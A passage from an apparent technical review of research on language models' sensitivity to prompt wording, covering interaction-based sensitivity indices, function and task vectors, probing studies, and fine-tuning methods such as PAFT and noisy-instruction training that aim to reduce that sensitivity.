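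Qin and colleagues see this as hidden unreliability that ordinary tests miss. The model could be reaching the same answer in a different way, which might fail on a slightly different question. But the effects come from text with words masked out, which users never send. A template could change how a model handles such text and have little influence on complete questions. Settling this would require checking whether questions with unstable interactions are more likely to get a different answer under a new template.

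Their sensitivity index, IPS, averages the relative change across all the important interactions:

$$\frac{|\tilde I_S - \tilde I'_S|}{\left(|\tilde I_S| + |\tilde I'_S|\right)/2}$$

Here $\tilde I_S$ and $\tilde I'_S$ are the rescaled effects under two templates. An effect scores 0.67 if it doubles and 2, the maximum, if it reverses direction. Across 50 open models, the index ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the lowest index is equivalent to every important effect changing by a factor of more than four. Models with a lower index gave more consistent answers, so the index has some practical relevance.

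The index was generally lower in larger models and in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions. It was higher in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, possibly because different templates activate different parts. Adding solved examples lowered the index, and for most models the first example lowered it the most. The Bayesian account would predict this, since one example can rule out many other tasks.

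All of these factors mainly stabilised interactions among a few words. Interactions among many words were initially the least stable and improved little. Qin and colleagues infer that models have difficulty learning stable complex patterns, but part of the difference may come from the formula used to calculate interactions. The effect of a set of four words combines 16 scores, and the effect of a set of ten combines 1,024. If a new template shifts each score independently by a similar amount, the effect of four words typically shifts 4 times as much as a single score, and the effect of ten words shifts 32 times as much. Effects of large sets would then look unstable even in a model that handled complex patterns as reliably as simple ones.

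## Evidence from inside models on how they represent a task

The measures used by Liu and Chu and by Qin and colleagues pick up any change in a model's computation under a new template, including changes unrelated to the task. To learn whether wording alters how a model represents the task itself, researchers have to isolate that representation. One way is to extract a vector (a list of numbers) from the model's activity on some prompts and insert it while the model processes another prompt that has no instructions or examples. If the model then performs the task, the vector carries information about which task to do.

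### Extracting and inserting a task

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds these vectors from attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, has 448 attention heads.

1. Give the model many few-shot prompts for one task $t$, such as "hot: cold, big: small, clean:". Keep the prompts it completes correctly, and average the output of each head $h$ at the last token to get $\bar a_h^t$.
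2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer show the task. Run this damaged prompt $\tilde p$ with one head's output replaced by its average, and record how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises:

$$\text{effect}(h) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_h := \bar a_h^t) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

3. Average the effects over many prompts and tasks, select the set $A$ of heads with the largest effects (ten in GPT-J), and add up their average outputs. The sum is the function vector:

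$$v_t = \sum_{h \in A} \bar a_h^t$$

4. Add $v_t$ to the hidden state at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the network.

When the new prompt contained only a query word, the vectors raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vectors restore.

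Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, independently found that a model compresses the examples in its prompt into a single vector, which they named a task vector. They took the whole hidden state at the last token, rather than the output of selected heads, and substituted it for the hidden state in a prompt without examples. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed if the model does nearly as well with it as with the examples, and better than with neither.

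Todd and colleagues also inserted their vectors into prompts that used 20 other templates and contained no examples. GPT-J's average accuracy rose from 6.2% to 40.0%, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences such as 'The word "x", means', after which GPT-J produced an antonym 55% of the time with the vector and 1.5% without it.

These results show that the later layers can use the same vector in many contexts. Every vector came from prompts in one style, so the results don't show whether the model forms the same vector when a user words the task differently.

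### Instructions compared with examples

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* by extracting function vectors from instructions as well as from examples. A user can ask for the capital of Egypt by listing other countries with their capitals or by writing "Map a country to its capital city". Davidson and colleagues used a large Llama model to write instructions for about 50 simple tasks and kept the five that worked best for each. Instead of shuffled examples, their uninformative prompts contained passages of ordinary text, sequences of tokens to which the model assigned about the same probability as the real instruction, or instructions for other tasks.

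The instruction vectors raised accuracy without examples from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. They came mostly from different attention heads than the vectors derived from examples. The 20 heads with the largest effects for instructions and the 20 for examples had 7 in common in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. Davidson and colleagues conclude that models use different, partly overlapping mechanisms for the two ways of presenting a task.

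The overlap is small but well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average. Some of the difference may come from the method, because the heads that repair shuffled examples need not be the ones that repair an irrelevant instruction. Adding both vectors usually helped more than adding either alone, which suggests they carry different information. In some models, however, adding the same vector twice worked about as well.

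Replacing examples with an instruction is also a much larger change than a paraphrase. The most important attention heads hardly differed between short and long instructions, which is some evidence of stability across wordings. But each vector was an average over five instructions, so the experiment couldn't detect whether two particular instructions produced different vectors. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their method's failure to find a common representation does not prove that none exists.

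*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* used a different method to find task representations shared by instructions and examples. It converted each attention head's output directly into the words it most favoured and looked for heads whose words described the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one head's output translated to "cities" both for "The capital city of Japan is" and for "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". For a prompt asking which company makes a product, it translated to "companies". On average, instructions and examples had 73% of these heads in common.

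They then inserted the heads' average outputs into a prompt that contained only "Japan:". Outputs from prompts with instructions and from prompts with examples raised accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not. The heads restored between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so they are only part of the mechanism.

On this account, a bad prompt activates the right representation too weakly. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the task's heads, and more strongly. Artificially strengthening the heads corrected some of the failures. An ambiguous example could also activate a competing task. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea", the model completed "Bluesmobile:" with "America" rather than the manufacturer, Dodge, because North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country. This fits the Bayesian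 account.

The 73% depends on a loose definition. A head counted if one of its top ten words described the task in at least a tenth of the prompts. The figure also covers only prompts that worked, although the comparison with failed prompts partly makes up for this. The 73% is compatible with the small overlap that Davidson and colleagues found, since the heads whose top words describe a task may not be the ones with the largest effect on the answer.

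### Formats and languages

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found this division directly. They presented seven relations between words, such as antonym and cause–effect, as open-ended English questions, open-ended questions in another language, and English multiple-choice questions. They selected one set of heads by their effect on the answer, as Todd and colleagues had. To select the second set, they compared each head's outputs across all pairs of prompts and chose the heads whose outputs were most alike when the relation was the same, whatever the format. They call the sum of the second set's outputs a concept vector.

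The two methods selected almost entirely different heads, with between zero and four of the top 20 in common in each of the four models. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions, while concept vectors stayed much more alike across the two formats.

Opiełka and colleagues then inserted both kinds of vector into English prompts that mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with a word such as "salty". The table shows which token gained the most probability in Llama 3.1 70B when they inserted an antonym vector.

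| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | "su", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

("su" is probably the start of *sucré*, French for "sweet".) The concept vector represented the relation but not the format, and it had almost no effect in prompts that didn't already contain the relation. The model therefore has a fairly abstract representation of "antonym", but this representation does little to start the task.

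The comparison is weaker evidence of prompt sensitivity than it appears. The correct reply to a multiple-choice question begins with a bracket, and the correct reply to a French question is in French, so a vector that helps produce the next token has to differ between these formats. The same experiment with two English paraphrases that require the same reply would better test whether models represent equivalent requests alike.

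Other experiments found more agreement between languages. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors for classifying emotions, extracted from prompts in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, had cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen3-8B and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) But Opiełka and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.90 between function vectors from prompts with the same type of format, even though the prompts covered several relations. A similarity of 0.94 could therefore reflect a shared format as well as a shared task.

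Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, found that a vector from translating English into one language also made correct translations into other languages more likely. This is evidence that models represent translation in general, but it concerns sharing between tasks more than between wordings, since translating into French and translating into Spanish are different tasks. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024), which is more relevant to wording, reports that texts with the same meaning in different languages have similar hidden states in the middle layers, and that interventions in English can steer a model that is processing another language. Since translations share few words, wording alone can't account for the similarity.

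### Hidden states grouped by format

Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, found much less sharing in models that play text-based games. Each prompt gave the goal, the possible actions, the player's inventory and a description of the scene. The researchers wrote this information in four formulations: separate lines, the same lines in another order, sections with XML-style tags, and ordinary prose. They compared hidden states for a household game.

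Hidden states for different situations in the same formulation had an average cosine similarity above 0.99 in all three models. For the same situation in different formulations, the similarity was 0.38 in the smallest model (78 million parameters), 0.47 in the next (780 million) and 0.55 in the largest (1.3 billion). The hidden states therefore depended much more on a prompt's layout and style than on its content. Reinforcement learning, which trained the models on the game by rewarding success, barely changed this, even when training included all four formulations.

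As with the formats that Sclar and colleagues detected in LLaMA-2-7B, this doesn't mean that a model has lost the content. Suppose the formulation contributes a component of length 10 to the hidden state and the situation contributes one of length 1 at right angles to it. Two unrelated situations with the same formulation then have a cosine of 100/101, or 0.99. Later layers could still recover the situation perfectly by using only the directions that encode it. The similarities measure what dominates the hidden state, which may not be what determines the action.

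The models are also small and old, and the similarity between formulations varied widely around the averages. In the 780-million-parameter model, the standard deviation was 0.46, which suggests that some pairs had almost identical hidden states and others had nearly unrelated ones.

### Truth in unfamiliar wording

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied more directly whether a model can still use a fact after its wording changes. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using only the model's hidden state at the end of each statement. They altered the statements with typos, extra punctuation, inverted word order ("Much to learn, you still have"), negation, and translation into French and Spanish.

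To measure how unfamiliar the new text was, they used perplexity, which is higher when the model finds the tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$ less probable:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right)$$

Each probe's score was how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, where 0.5 is guessing. On simple statements in their original form, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96. Scores fell as perplexity rose, as they did on three other datasets and, to varying degrees, in all the model families tested. The decline was about as steep for questions the model answered correctly on a benchmark, so a correct answer to the standard wording didn't indicate a more robust representation.

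Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version of the text, so a lower score means that truth had become harder to extract from the hidden state, not that the probe had never seen alterations such as typos. They conclude that models learn shallow representations of knowledge, tied to the form in which it appeared in the training data.

Some of their results fit this conclusion poorly. Translation lowered the scores without raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity can't explain that drop, although errors by the translation software might. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, showed the steepest decline under the probe, but when Haller and colleagues asked the models directly whether statements were true, robustness increased slightly with size. The probe may have been worse at extracting information from the larger hidden state, even though the model could still use it. The size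 of the decline is also uncertain, because the paper gives the slope for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU as −1.76 in one analysis and −0.53 in another.

Haller and colleagues did not test ordinary paraphrases, which they consider hard to generate reliably. Their result fits the losses from typos in Brittlebench, but it does less to explain why a fluent rewording would change an answer.

### The argument for a fundamental limit

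Together, these findings might seem to show that prompt sensitivity is a fundamental limit of language models. Written out, the argument has four premises.

1. Different wordings enter the network as different numbers, and nothing in its design makes it treat them alike.
2. Trained models represent the same task differently when its wording changes.
3. These differences in representation cause the differences in answers.
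4. No training could remove the differences and leave the model useful.

Evidence for the first three premises can easily be mistaken for evidence of the fourth, because "models aren't invariant to wording" can mean that exact invariance isn't guaranteed, that current training doesn't produce invariance, or that no training could produce it.

Exact invariance to a prompt's wording isn't guaranteed. *All or None* (2024) notes in its formal analysis that a next-token predictor can assign different representations to two paraphrases of a question. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states, both in a newly initialised transformer and after any finite amount of training. "Almost surely" means that exceptions have probability zero if the initial weights are random. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects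 Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to next-token probabilities. Computers round numbers, so two prompts could still give identical results in practice.

The theorem rules out perfect equality but doesn't establish how large the differences are. A model could satisfy it and still never change an answer at temperature zero. For example, if one wording gives the answer "B" a probability of 0.9000 and another gives it 0.9001, the user gets "B" both times.

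The claim about current training has the most evidence, including experiments by Davidson, Opiełka, Aissi and Haller, the benchmark losses, and Liu and Chu's measurements of the distance between hidden states. This evidence supports incomplete invariance, with wide variation between models and kinds of prompt change. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 42 models' responses to open-ended requests and found an average similarity of 0.82 between repeated responses to one prompt and 0.78 between responses to paraphrases. By that measure, rewording had little effect beyond ordinary random variation. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 was also almost fully consistent on all but the longest logic puzzles.

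The third premise is also weaker than it first appears, since a different internal state need not produce a different answer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gives a small but clear example. Llama-3.2-3B received a counting question, with a correct answer of 10, in five wordings. At the start of one late layer, the hidden state favoured 10 under two wordings, and the model answered 10 to one and 14 to the other. Under the other three, the state favoured 8, and the model answered 8 twice and 10 once. The model therefore answered 10 both when the state favoured 10 and when it favoured 8. States that favoured the same number also led to different answers, but they must have differed in other ways, since this comparison reduces each state to a single number.

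Showing that no training could produce invariance would take a different kind of evidence. The review *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theoretical results that a model can't be both perfectly robust to every permitted change and highly accurate. Whether this applies depends on which changes are permitted. If they include any change of one letter, a perfectly robust model has to treat "to shame him" and "to shave him" alike and will misjudge one of them. But a change that preserves meaning leaves the correct answer the same by definition. For questions with one correct answer, a model that always answered correctly would therefore give the same answer to every wording, so perfect accuracy and invariance can't conflict in principle.

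The Bayesian account shows that a model that ignored the difference between two cues would predict ordinary text less well. This helps explain why pretraining doesn't make models invariant to such differences, but fine-tuning can use a different objective. Davidson and colleagues found signs that fine-tuning changes how models represent instructions. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers released a version from each stage of training, instruction vectors became more effective after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses.

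Aissi and colleagues changed the hidden states more directly, by adding a term to the training loss that rewarded similar states for the same situation in different formulations. The average similarity of these states rose from 0.38–0.55 to 0.81–0.94. States for different situations in the same formulation were still more alike, at 0.91–0.99, so the formulation still influenced them strongly. The experiment used only four formulations and models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, but it shows that training can bring these representations closer together.

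A much larger model may show the same effect, though with its own reasoning text rather than a user's prompt. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes it as unclear to what extent current models would keep their conclusions if someone paraphrased their reasoning partway through. It cites Anthropic's published report on its Mythos model as a sign that current models tolerate some forms of this paraphrasing with additional training.

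## Ordinary fine-tuning measured before and after

Aissi and colleagues added a term to the training loss that made models represent different prompt formulations more similarly. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such term. A developer typically writes one instruction, attaches it to several thousand examples and trains the model to give the right answers. This could make the model less sensitive to wording, because it gets better at the task, or more sensitive, because it was trained on only one wording.

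### The problem with comparing released models

Much of the evidence that fine-tuning reduces sensitivity comes from comparing published models. Qin and colleagues found a lower sensitivity index in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions. But a published instruction-tuned model has often also gone through preference tuning or reinforcement learning, on data that its developer may not disclose. Models from different companies or generations may also differ in their pretraining. Llama 3.3 70B lost far less accuracy than Llama 3.1 70B when given a persona, but the comparison doesn't show which change in training was responsible.

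Choi makes a similar objection to earlier work and avoids the problem by measuring the same model before and after one fine-tuning run. The starting weights, test questions, wordings and scoring method stay the same, so a change in sensitivity must come from that run or from chance. Repeating the run with other random seeds gives some idea of how much of the change is due to chance.

### One training instruction, ten paraphrases

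Choi fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to judge whether a passage answers a search query. The training data were 10,000 query–passage pairs from MS MARCO, a standard search dataset. Each run used a low-rank adapter and one fixed instruction. Instruction A asked whether the passage answers the query. Instruction B added a long definition that counted only direct, substantial answers and excluded passages that merely shared the topic. Choi ran each combination of model and instruction with three random seeds.

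In the test, each model ranked 100 candidate passages $p$ for every query $q$ by the score

$$s(q,p) = \log P(\text{Relevant} \mid q,p) - \log P(\text{Irrelevant} \mid q,p).$$

Each model ranked passages under ten paraphrases of the instruction, none identical to a training instruction. Choi scored the rankings with nDCG@10, which is 1 when the most relevant passages fill the top ten places in the best possible order. A model's sensitivity is the standard deviation of its ten scores.

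Ranking has an advantage over classification here, because the order of the passages doesn't change if a new wording increases the model's tendency to call a passage relevant by the same amount for every passage. The label biases that Zhao and colleagues described can therefore affect the ranking only if they are stronger for some passages than for others.

| Model | Average grade: before | After A | After B | Sensitivity: before | After A | After B |
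|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.3745 | 0.5244 | 0.5015 | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.6383 | 0.7240 | 0.7096 | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.7096 | 0.7405 | 0.7293 | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Fine-tuning reduced sensitivity by about 70% in the smallest model and 55% in the middle one, whichever instruction Choi trained with. In the smallest model, the reduction came mainly from higher grades on the worst wordings. After training with A, its grade on a one-line version of the instruction rose from 0.20 to 0.48, while its grade on the wording that had worked best rose only from 0.48 to 0.54. The smallest model was still about twice as sensitive as the 8-billion-parameter model had been before this fine-tuning.

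In the largest model, sensitivity fell by 31% with instruction A and rose by 50% with instruction B. To test how much these changes depended on the choice of test queries, Choi redrew the queries at random 10,000 times and recalculated everything. For the two smaller models, the 95% intervals for all the changes were below zero. For the largest, the interval ran from −0.0151 to +0.0032 with A and from −0.0073 to +0.0166 with B, so neither change is statistically reliable. But the difference between the two changes was 0.0103, with an interval of 0.0021 to 0.0173, which excludes zero.

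The difference can be reliable when neither change is, because both changes use the same measurement from before training, which cancels out:

$$(S_B - S_{\text{before}}) - (S_A - S_{\text{before}}) = S_B - S_A$$

Suppose one redraw of the queries gives a sensitivity of 0.008 before training, 0.009 after A and 0.019 after B, so sensitivity rises with both A and B. Another redraw gives 0.020, 0.008 and 0.018, so it falls with both. The direction of each change is uncertain, but sensitivity is 0.010 higher after B than after A both times. Choi's result therefore shows that the choice of training instruction affected the 8-billion-parameter model's sensitivity. It doesn't show that A lowered sensitivity or that B raised it.

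A third instruction, with a definition less detailed than B's, gave almost the same difference from A (0.0106), and both differences were positive for all three seeds. The third instruction only partly replicates the result for B, because both comparisons use the same three models trained with A. If those models were unusually stable, both differences would be too large. Choi also cautions that three instructions are too few to tell whether A is the exception.

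Most of the difference came from three of the ten wordings. Models trained on B did worse than those trained on A by 0.037 on the one-line instruction and by 0.018 and 0.026 on two others, but by an average of only 0.004 on the remaining seven. A model trained with a long definition may come to depend on it and do worse when the instruction is terse. B's stricter standard also arguably makes it a slightly different task.

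Choi repeated the experiment on two models from other developers. In Gemma-2-9B, sensitivity fell from 0.0086 to 0.0059 with A and 0.0083 with B. This is the same pattern as in Qwen3 8B, but the difference between A and B could be due to chance. In Mistral-7B, sensitivity changed little, from 0.0174 to 0.0165 with A and 0.0155 with B. Mistral-7B started out more sensitive than Qwen3 8B and still barely improved, so having little sensitivity left to remove can't be the whole explanation for the larger models' results.

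All of these models were already instruction-tuned when Choi began, so "before" means before training on this task. The experiment measures the effect of a further, narrow round of SFT. Measuring the effect of the initial instruction tuning requires starting from base models.

### Instruction tuning from a base model

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, did this with the POSIX index, which they had developed a year earlier. Their subject was a detail of the training loss. Conventional instruction tuning rewards a model for predicting the response but not for predicting the prompt. They gave each part its own weight:

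$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\lambda_p \sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \lambda_r \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{N}$$

Here $x_t$ are the prompt's tokens, $y_t$ are the response's tokens, and $N$ is the number of tokens with nonzero weight. The full loss sums these terms over all training examples. Conventional tuning sets $\lambda_p = 0$ and $\lambda_r = 1$.

A small prompt weight can change what the model mainly trains on. Suppose a prompt has 30 tokens with an average loss of 3, and its response has 10 tokens with an average loss of 1. The conventional loss counts only the response tokens, so it is 10/10 = 1. With $\lambda_p = 0.2$ and $\lambda_r = 0.6$, the weighted loss is (0.2 × 90 + 0.6 × 10)/40 = 0.6, and three quarters of it comes from the prompt.

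Chatterjee and colleagues tried every combination of two weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, except zero for both. They did this for five base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three instruction datasets with about 1,000 to 150,000 examples. That made 35 settings for each of the 15 pairs of model and dataset, or 525 trained models. They then measured sensitivity to typos, new layouts and paraphrases on 5,000 prompts.

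The conventional weights gave the lowest sensitivity in one of the 15 pairs. This is weak evidence against them, because if the weights made no difference, each of the 35 settings would be expected to give the lowest sensitivity in fewer than one of the 15 pairs.

Conventional instruction tuning often made a model more sensitive than its base model, and Llama-3-8B became more sensitive with all three datasets. Lower response weights consistently reduced sensitivity. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend a moderate response weight because it combined lower sensitivity with good benchmark scores.

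They suspect that full weight on the responses encourages a model to memorise response patterns. They also found that conventional tuning made the prompts less probable to the model, while the probability of the correct responses mostly stayed about the same. With the best-performing weights, the prompts became more probable in the Gemma and Llama models, and they think this helps a model understand instructions. Mistral-7B's best setting on the dataset they examined gave the prompt no weight, so training on prompts can't be essential.

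Another possible explanation is that a low response weight shifts training away from the responses, so the model may have changed less in how it answers. Tuning can also raise the POSIX index without changing any answer that a user sees. The test prompts came from one of the three training datasets, and a model that had memorised a response to the original wording would show a larger drop in that response's likelihood under a paraphrase. Memorisation can't explain the result for Llama-3-8B, which also became more sensitive after training on the other two datasets. Each setting had only one run, so nobody knows how much the index varies by chance.

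These results are compatible with Choi's. Choi measured how well a model ranked passages on the one task it was trained for, while Chatterjee and colleagues measured changes in probability across thousands of different requests. Training can make a model steadier on one task but less steady on requests in general.

### An earlier experiment with chess

*When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024), a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that the layout of the training prompt matters much more than its wording. In the experiment, GPT-3.5 continued chess games from a random point, and the post reports how often it chose an illegal move. Some prompts gave the game so far as one block of standard notation and varied the instructions around it. Others split the same game into a conversation, with White's and Black's moves in alternating messages. Before fine-tuning, the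 rate of illegal moves ranged from roughly 5% to a little over 25% among prompts that almost always got a move in reply.

The experimenters then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-3.5 on each kind of prompt. Among the copies trained on the block layout, the differences due to wording largely disappeared, and the copies often chose the same move. The copies trained on the conversation layout still made illegal moves more often than the block copies. Their moves also matched the fine-tuned block copies' moves less often than they matched the original model's moves on a block prompt, so training hadn't led the two groups to play the same way.

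The post was originally titled *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, which generalized from this result. Commenters objected that GPT-3.5 had probably seen a lot of chess in exactly the block notation. They also asked how many examples and runs the result was based on, and suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service trained only a small adapter. One proposed the post's current, narrower title. These are good objections, and GPT-3.5 is many generations old.

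The experiment tested each copy on the layout it had trained on, so the results show how well a model can learn from a given layout. They don't show how one trained model's performance changes when the layout changes, so they don't measure prompt sensitivity as Choi defines it.

### Learning the task, the wording or both

When every training example has the same instruction, a model can lower its loss by getting better at the task or at responding to that particular wording. If a model scores 60% under every wording before training, three outcomes are possible afterward.

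| What the model learned | Score on the training wording | Average score on new wordings |
|---|---|---|
| The task | 80% | 80% |
| The training wording only | 80% | 60% |
| Some of both | 80% | 72% |

All three cases score 80% on the training wording, and only the second column distinguishes them. The average can still hide large differences between the new wordings, so the standard deviation is also needed.

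Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training Prompt Matters*, show that testing a model only with its training prompt can miss large effects of that prompt's wording on other tasks. They trained models on one task, then on a second task with one of 21 equivalent prompts, and tested them on both tasks and on others not used in training. Scores on the second task, where each model was tested with its own training prompt, were nearly the same, but scores on the other tasks differed widely. In one case with Llama-2-7B-chat, training on "Create a concise summary based on the provided Amazon product review" gave a score on the earlier task 65% below the result with the original prompt, while training on "Using Amazon's products reviews provided, create a Summary of the review" gave a score 91% above it.

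Shi and colleagues conclude that the effect isn't random because the prompts that preserved the earlier task also tended to help on unseen tasks. But a training run that went badly by chance would also lower a model's scores on many tasks at once. They also found that prompts under which the model had a lower loss before training tended to do less damage, probably because a model has to change less to fit a prompt it already handles well. This is better evidence, since a chance event during training couldn't produce a correlation with something measured beforehand.

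Choi's product-search experiment can separate the two kinds of learning because its ten test wordings included both training instructions. Accuracy on written answers was as follows:

| Test wording | Before | Trained on instruction 1 | Trained on instruction 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction 1 | 64.8% | 70.3% | 68.8% |
| Instruction 10 | 66.5% | 68.3% | 69.6% |
| Average of the other eight | 65.6% | 66.7% | 66.5% |

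Each set of fine-tuned models did better than the other on its own training instruction, by 1.5 and 1.3 points, and the two sets were almost equal on the other eight instructions. The sets need to be compared with each other because some instructions may be easier to improve on. For example, even the models that had never trained on instruction 1 gained 4 points on it. Training on the exact wording therefore gave an advantage of about 1.4 points, slightly more than the roughly 1 point that the models gained on the eight instructions neither set had seen. With forced choice, the other scoring method, the advantage was about 1 point. Choi gives no confidence intervals for this experiment, but the pattern is what one would expect if the models learned partly from the exact wording and partly in a way that carries over to other wordings.

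In other training experiments, models learned more of the task. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce random numbers from a named probability distribution, always using the same template. They then reworded the request in four ways. Even under the worst rewording, the trained models followed the distribution more closely than the original model did under its best. In *VWEN* (2026), a study of small models that paraphrase Vietnamese text, an instruction wording absent from training lowered scores by between 0 and 0.06. Sadrieh found that wording mattered more. The choice of a single training template shifted accuracy by as much as 8.4 points on average, and the best template differed from model to model.

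Fine-tuning might also make a model less sensitive to paraphrases by teaching it to ignore the instruction, and none of these measurements rules this out. If the instruction is identical in every training example, it carries no information about the answer, so the model could learn to judge relevance whenever it sees a query and a passage. Choi's ten test instructions all describe the same task, so good scores on them could come from either ignoring the instruction or understanding the task better. A suitable test would keep the same queries and passages but change the task, for example to deciding whether the passage mentions a date, and check whether the model still rates relevance.

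## Training methods designed to make models ignore wording

If a model learns partly from the exact wording of its training instruction, an obvious remedy is to vary the wording. The simplest version keeps the ordinary fine-tuning loss but averages it over a set of templates $\mathcal{T}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{varied}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \log P(y \mid t(q))$$

Here $t(q)$ is question $q$ in template $t$, and the desired answer $y$ is the same for every template. If the model gives $y$ a probability of 0.9 under one template and 0.3 under another, 92% of the combined loss comes from the second. The wordings that the model handles badly therefore have the most influence on training.

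### Many wordings of one task

For *PAFT* (prompt-agnostic fine-tuning), Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) had ten language models write prompts for each task, some after seeing human-written examples and some without. They trained on 400 of these prompts and kept 50 others for testing. PAFT picks a prompt at random, uses it for a few training steps (four by default), then picks another.

Low-rank adapters were trained for LLaMA3-8B and tested on five sets of reasoning and reading questions. The table gives averages over all five.

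| Training | Accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 8.4 points |
| One prompt written by a person | 81.9% | 4.8 |
| The training prompt with the highest accuracy | 80.3% | 3.6 |
| PAFT, new prompt every four steps | 87.5% | 1.3 |

Picking the best single prompt did not improve accuracy over using one a person chose. Using a variety of prompts helped much more, and about ten good ones were usually enough for most of the benefit.

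The test prompts were new to the model, but they came from the same ten language models as the training prompts and described the same task. The PAFT models also finished the tests more than four times as fast as models trained on a human-written prompt, which Wei and colleagues attribute to shorter output. Part of the accuracy gain may therefore come from learning to give a plain answer whatever the prompt looks like.

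Picking wordings at random may not be best, and Wei and colleagues suggest favouring prompts with a higher loss. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) similarly criticises the usual practice of selecting paraphrases for similarity or diversity rather than for their ability to expose a model's factual errors. *RoParQ* (2025) fine-tunes models on paraphrases combined with written reasoning, and reports that this made small models about as consistent as larger ones.

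### Damaged instructions

A cruder way to vary instructions is to add noise to them. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tuned four Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 base models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on about 123,000 examples. They used six kinds of noise: misspelling words, deleting function words such as "the", and deleting, shuffling, replacing or inserting words at random. They varied the share of noisy training instructions from 0% to 100%. They left the inputs and desired responses intact, so the loss was still $-\log P(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the desired response and $x$ includes the instruction, noisy or not.

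The gains were mostly small. When every test instruction was noisy, Llama 3.1 70B scored 72.8% on MMLU after fully noisy training and 71.4% after clean training. Qwen2.5 7B gained more on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but this only made up for a loss from clean training, which had lowered its score on noisy prompts from 54.9% to 50.6%. Training with noise in half the instructions brought the score back to 54.8%. The results on GSM8K are hard to interpret, because every model scored lowest when a quarter of the test instructions were noisy and improved as that share rose.

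Alajrami and colleagues also tuned Llama 3.1 8B on instructions with all their words in random order. It scored 62.3% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 60.9% after training on intact instructions. The difference could easily be chance, but scrambling did not visibly hurt performance. They suggest that the model can infer the task largely from the input. If so, a model can do well in fine-tuning without relying much on the instruction, a possibility that Choi's paraphrase tests did not rule out.

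### A penalty for different answers

When a model is trained on varied wordings, each wording is a separate example, and the loss doesn't compare the model's answers across them. In *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024) added a loss term that makes this comparison. Their models converted requests to a voice assistant into an intent, such as setting an alarm, and details called slots, such as the time. For each request, they generated an altered version using synonyms, a paraphrase, or similar-sounding words like those speech recognition produces by mistake ("give mi moore lite" for "give me more lite").

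Their method, PPCL, has three terms:

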